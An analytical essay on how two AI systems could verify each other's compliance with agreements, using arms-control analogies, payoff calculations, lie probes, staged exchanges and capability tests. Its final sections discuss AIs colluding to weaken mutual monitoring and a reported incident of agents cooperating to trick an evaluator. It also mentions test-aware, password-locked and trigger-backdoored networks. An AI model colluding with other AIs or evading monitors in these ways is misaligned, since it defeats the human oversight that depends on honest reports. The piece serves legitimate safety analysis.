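A bounded claim helps A only if it concerns a way B could gain by breaking the agreement. A can therefore start with the most profitable violation, look for a property of B that would reveal it or make it impossible, and check whether A's test for that property is reliable enough. With A and B's payoffs, the test's detection rate must exceed its false-alarm rate by at least 33⅓ percentage points.

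### Enough certainty for the stakes

Arms control shows that an agreement can work without certainty that every party is complying. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They cite US Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. He testified that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but argued that the treaty's layers of checks were effective enough.

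How much certainty states want depends on how badly a secret violation could hurt them. Harack and colleagues point out that states worked on verification for decades before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Under the inspection inequality, A likewise needs to catch a larger share of violators when B would gain more by cheating. With a 5% false-alarm rate, A needs to catch 38% of violators if B would receive 3 by cheating, and 96% if B would receive 50.

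Nuclear safeguards use a standard based on this idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb (8 kg for plutonium), in time for other states to respond. It doesn't try to account for every gram. How often inspectors have to visit depends partly on a state's break-out time, which is the time it would need to build a weapon.

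A and B could adopt both ideas. They might define a significant violation as copying A's encryption keys and ignore stray contact with A's machines. If elicitation tests suggest that B would need at least 60 days to reach the keys, A should look for signs of an attempt more often than once every 60 days.

But plutonium is easier to keep track of than a neural network. If a state diverts 8 kg, its declared stock is 8 kg short, whereas B's developer can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows the lowest test score at which an AI becomes a threat. Better prompts can also raise what an unchanged network can do, so a capability bound needs an expiry date. And B might need no preparation to cheat, since a network with a hidden trigger could break its promise on the next input. However, A can put copies of B through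 thousands of simulated opportunities to cheat, which a treaty inspector can't do with a foreign government.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements between states mostly don't address what a network would do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how states could locate each other's AI chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that an evaluation used the right model. They warn that even if states solved these problems, the science of evaluation might be too immature for them to verify many important properties. Harack and colleagues also focus on hardware and on how developers make AI systems, and think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with serious effort. This work could help A confirm that the file it inspected is the one that runs, but it adds little to what A can learn from the file.

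### Six agreements

The table lists six agreements, starting with the one that requires A to know least about B.

| Agreement | Most profitable violation | Property that would reveal or remove it | Is present evidence strong enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference for a term | B breaks into A's machines | B lacks the skill to break in | For modest temptations and attacks that A can demonstrate |
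| A ceiling on one capability | B hides the skill, or gets it from a tool | A fine-tuned copy of B stays below the ceiling | For skills that A can teach, but not for skills beyond A's own |
| An exchange in stages | B accepts A's last delivery and withholds its own | B has no plan to stop delivering at the end | Possibly, if the goods can be divided and the last stage is small |
| Honest reporting on one subject | B sends a false or selective report | B's activations show no sign of lying as it reports | Only if A also checks some of the reports |
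| Joint action | B holds back effort, or changes sides | B can do its share and will try to | For B's ability, but not for its effort |
| A shared successor or merged goals | B misstates its goals, or biases the successor | B's goals are the ones it declares | No |

Non-interference is the least demanding agreement because A has only one kind of harm to rule out and can watch its own machines for it. A low score after thorough fine-tuning is reasonable evidence that B lacks the skill for attacks that A knows how to demonstrate. Nobody has shown that this method would catch 96% of prepared violators, which is what A would need if B could gain 50. A skilled but honest B can't pass the test, so A would have to rely on lie probes and simulated opportunities to cheat, which are weaker evidence.

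Suppose A and B instead agree that neither will be able to write malicious software above a certain standard. Merely having the ability would violate the agreement and would leave no trace on A's machines, so A depends entirely on testing B. This agreement fits the available evidence best, because B's promise is itself a capability bound. The agreement must also cover the tools and other networks that B can use, since a weak network could direct a strong one.

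### Working through a staged exchange

Suppose A and B each have ten datasets that the other wants. Sending all ten lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so a complete swap gives each AI a net gain of 2. They could swap everything at once or one dataset each in ten stages. The figures below follow from these payoffs and are not a published result.

Dividing the trade into stages doesn't by itself make cheating less attractive, because it reduces the temptation and the punishment by the same factor. With every payoff divided by ten, B receives 0.2 in a single stage if both deliver, 0.3 if only A delivers, 0 if neither does, and −0.1 if only B does. The inspection inequality for one stage is 0.3d − 0.3f ≥ 0.1, which is still d − f ≥ 1/3.

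Stages help because A can stop delivering once B cheats. The table shows what B receives in total if A responds this way.

| Stage at which B first withholds a dataset | B's total payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| Never | 2.0 |

B gains from cheating only at the last stage, because A then has nothing left to withhold. But that can be enough to prevent the whole exchange. If A expects B to cheat at stage ten, A will withhold its own tenth dataset. Stage nine is then the last one that matters, so B has a reason to cheat there, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage.

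An inspection before the exchange can prevent this. Suppose A sends nothing if the inspection flags B. A flagged B sends one dataset, receives nothing and stops, which leaves it with −0.1. B's expected payoffs are:

Honest: (1 − f) × 2 − f × 0.1

Cheating at the last stage: (1 − d) × 2.1 − d × 0.1

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest B expects 1.895, and B does better by staying honest if A detects at least 9.3% of the violators that cheat at the end. If all ten datasets were swapped at once, A would have to detect at least 38%. The threshold is lower here because a violator risks the whole trade to gain 0.1.

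That 9.3% may still be hard to achieve. The violator behaves exactly like an honest AI for nine stages and may be the hardest kind to detect, so A has to measure its detection rate on violators of that kind. A has the same temptation at stage ten, so B needs to inspect A too. Both also need a reason to act on a flag, as in any trade that a flag would end.

The parties can shrink the last stage by making each stage half as large as the one before. After nine stages, the tenth contains only 1/512 of the total, and cheating there gains about 0.002. In each earlier stage, the remaining datasets are worth as much as the current ones, so B would lose twice what it gained by cheating. However, half the value changes hands in the first stage. If the stages doubled in size instead, the last would contain about half the total, and nine honest deliveries would be poor evidence about the tenth. Leskelä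 notes more generally that when stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later.

B could also cheat by sending worthless data in the later stages. Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic escrow that would make this harder. Each party commits to all its information at the start and reveals it piece by piece, so it can't substitute something else later. The original commitment could still contain false data, so each party should be able to open some of the other's pieces at random.

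Some goods can't be divided this way. Half of a password may be useless, and nine-tenths of a description of a security flaw may be enough to work out the rest. In either case, most of the value is transferred at a single point, so the inspection has to be as good as it would be for a single trade.

### Reports, joint action and merged goals

Suppose B agrees to tell A each week whether it has seen intruders on their shared network. B could gain by hiding an intrusion, so A could run a lie probe on B's activations while B writes its report. On models trained to lie, the better of Cooney and colleagues' two probes fell just short of the gap A needs.

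Random checks could make up the difference. Suppose the probe flags 35% of false reports and 5% of honest ones, and A also investigates a random 6% of all reports before relying on them. If an investigation always exposes a false report, the chance that a false report escapes both checks is 0.65 × 0.94, or about 61%. A catches the other 39%, which is 34 points above the probe's false-alarm rate and just enough. B might still mislead A with a true report that leaves something out. A lie probe isn't built to detect omissions, so A's investigations have to look for them too.

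Agreements on joint action are harder to verify by inspection because B must do something useful instead of merely refraining from harm. If A and B agree to defend their network together, B could hold back, let A do the demanding work and claim to have done its best. A single demonstration can show A that B is capable of its share. Establishing whether B will make the effort in situations neither party foresaw is much closer to establishing what its goals are. The parties can avoid part of this problem by dividing the work into contributions that both can see, which turns the joint action into a staged exchange.

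The most ambitious agreement is to merge goals, which Leskelä suggests might be possible for AIs whose goals fit into a compact formula. Suppose two AIs, A and B, build a successor that picks the plan with the higher total value to them. Plan X is worth 6 to B and nothing to A, while plan Y is worth 5 to B and 3 to A, so the successor should pick Y by 8 to 6. If B falsely claims that Y is worth nothing to it, the successor picks X by 6 to 3, and B gains 1 while A loses 3. To catch this, A would have to know what B really values, which no bounded claim can establish.

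A narrower alternative is to share a delegate. Leskelä discusses AIs that bargain through an agent trained for one negotiation while the other side watches the training. A and B could train a delegate together in the same way. It would have less influence than a successor, so a mistake in its goals would do less damage. But it could still learn something that neither party intended, and Leskelä notes that a more generally capable agent would probably have to carry out whatever the delegate agreed to.

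### Combining evidence

Several modest claims can add up to a useful one. Suppose copies of B, fine-tuned to break into machines like A's, fail in all of 30,000 simulated attempts. A can then be 95% confident that each attempt succeeds no more than about 0.01% of the time. A still needs to know how many attempts B could make. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to limit this number, in which a data centre accounts for its chip-hours until too few are left unexplained for a violation. If B's data centre supplies a million chip-hours a month and accounts for 98% of them, 20,000 are unexplained. At 100 chip-hours per attempt, that allows 200 attempts, which puts the chance of a break-in at no more than about 2% a month.

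This figure is low because the term is short. Over a year, the same limit would be 24%. The calculation assumes that B's copies can't improve by learning from failed attempts, and that B has no other chips. The second assumption is hard to check because secret chip production could make such accounts misleading, as Harack and colleagues point out.

A can also run more checks during the term, but repeating the same test on the same inputs would give the same result because B's weights don't change. A later check is useful only if it examines something new, such as B's activations during its current work, chip-hours that B's developer can't explain, or how a copy of B responds to a better elicitation method.

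A has to be especially careful when it combines error rates. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that violators evade 20% and 5% of the time. The chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. If the checks were not independent, and every violator that evaded the better check also evaded the other, the chance would be 5%, and A would gain nothing from the weaker check.

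Wrongly assuming that the two checks are independent could lead A to accept a deal that B has an incentive to break. Suppose the checks together raise false alarms for 10% of honest subjects, so an honest B expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If the checks are independent, B has no incentive to cheat unless undetected cheating would give it more than 170. If they share a blind spot, that threshold could be as low as 34. An A that multiplied the rates without checking for independence could agree to a deal in which undetected cheating would give B 100.

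Many of A's methods probably share blind spots. An interview, a lie probe and a search for suspicious features all examine B under test conditions, so a network that behaves differently when it recognizes a test might pass all three. Checks that depend on different facts work better together. For example, a password-locked network might pass every behavioural test that doesn't involve training, but Harack and colleagues suggest that inspecting the training code and data might reveal the password. Investigating B's reports at random also complements a lie probe well, because B can't arrange for its lies to escape both.

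A can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same planted violators and counting how many pass both. Until then, A should assume the pair is no better than the stronger check alone.

### Arrangements outside the weights

Leskelä's warning about changes made before an inspection applies even if B does not intend to deceive, because B might not know about the changes. If another copy of B, or B's developer, had planted a program on A's network, B could honestly deny it and pass a lie probe.

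A can respond by narrowing what it needs to check. A planted program has to reach A's machines before it can damage them, so A could search or rebuild those machines before the term begins. The parties could also run B in a closed environment that both have inspected. These precautions work best for non-interference agreements, where A knows which systems are at risk. They help much less with joint action, where B's secret arrangement might be with a third party A has never dealt with.

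Another option is to make the agreement depend less on B. B could place a deposit with a simple device that pays A if B fails to deliver. Leskelä notes that simple automatic mechanisms can be easy to understand from outside but can't represent complicated agreements. Leskelä adds that a clever agent might have arranged the surroundings so that it can cheat anyway. Leskelä also thinks that requiring the parties to hide no relevant information would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences in their beliefs could matter.

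### When one AI is better at hiding

Leskelä expects AIs to differ in competence, either overall or in particular areas, and suggests that this could make concealment workable. The difference would also make A's error rates unreliable, because A measures its detection rate on violators that its own side built. If B's developer can build violators that are harder to detect, the true detection rate is lower, and A can't tell by how much.

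Some claims, such as those based on storage limits or cryptographic proofs, don't depend on the inspector's skill, so they hold up against a cleverer opponent. But these claims tend to be narrow. An inspector may be able to show that B hasn't memorized A's archive of keys, but not that B will report intruders honestly.

A could also ask other AIs about B. Leskelä describes networks in which AIs vouch for each other, because some pairs share components or a history that makes them easier to read. Suppose A can read a third AI, C, and C can read B. If A is 90% sure that C is honest, and would be 90% sure that B is honest if an honest C vouched for it, the chance that both are honest is about 81%. This chance falls further with each extra link, and A should trust C less if C would benefit from the agreement. If B is far more capable than any AI that A could ask, A's remaining protection is to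 agree only to deals in which being deceived would do it little harm.

### Whether humans should want these agreements

The people who oversee A and B might not want them to cooperate. Suppose their developers have each AI check the other's work and reward it for reporting misconduct. Each gains by reporting, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which silence is the cooperative choice, and anything that lets A verify B's silence weakens the oversight. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of this kind of collusion. They warn that collusion could undermine safety methods such as debate, where AIs challenge each other's arguments, and using one AI to monitor another.

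According to reports of a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. This is evidence that AI agents can work together against an evaluation, but not that inspecting each other's weights would make them more likely to do so.

Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control what AIs can learn about each other. In their simulations, AIs cooperated only above a sharp threshold of transparency, so keeping them below it would have prevented collusion. The evidence for this threshold so far comes only from toy programs. Their theorem about undetectable deviations also suggests giving each AI a private channel for reporting the other to humans. If B can report A without changing anything that A can observe, A can't make its own silence depend on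 B's, so each AI does better by reporting.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives more weight to the harm AIs could do by failing to cooperate. It counts both conflict and collusion as ways groups of AIs can fail, and its definition of conflict includes wars, legal disputes and the exhaustion of shared resources. Because a lack of trust can prevent agreements that would benefit everyone involved, it recommends research on transparency between AIs and on monitoring that protects privacy. It also recommends research on limiting AIs' power to commit themselves, since commitments can make threats more credible and mistakes harder to undo.

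Leskelä gives a reason to think that inspection would help AIs make credible promises more than credible threats. The recipient of a promise is willing to examine the evidence that it is genuine, but the target of a threat can refuse to. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they can make a threat credible without the target's help.

These views are compatible if humans can choose which claims the AIs can verify. Evidence that B can't break into A's machines would help prevent conflict, and it reveals little about whether B would cover up A's misconduct. To collude with B, A needs evidence that B would stay silent. An arbitrator under human control could tell A whether B can break in but refuse to say whether B would stay silent.

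That control would be incomplete because AIs built from the same base model may know a lot about each other without any inspection. In theory, a single number that measures their similarity can be enough to sustain cooperation. Developers could reduce the risk of unwanted cooperation by choosing a monitor from a different model family, but that would also make it harder for the two AIs to reach agreements their developers want.
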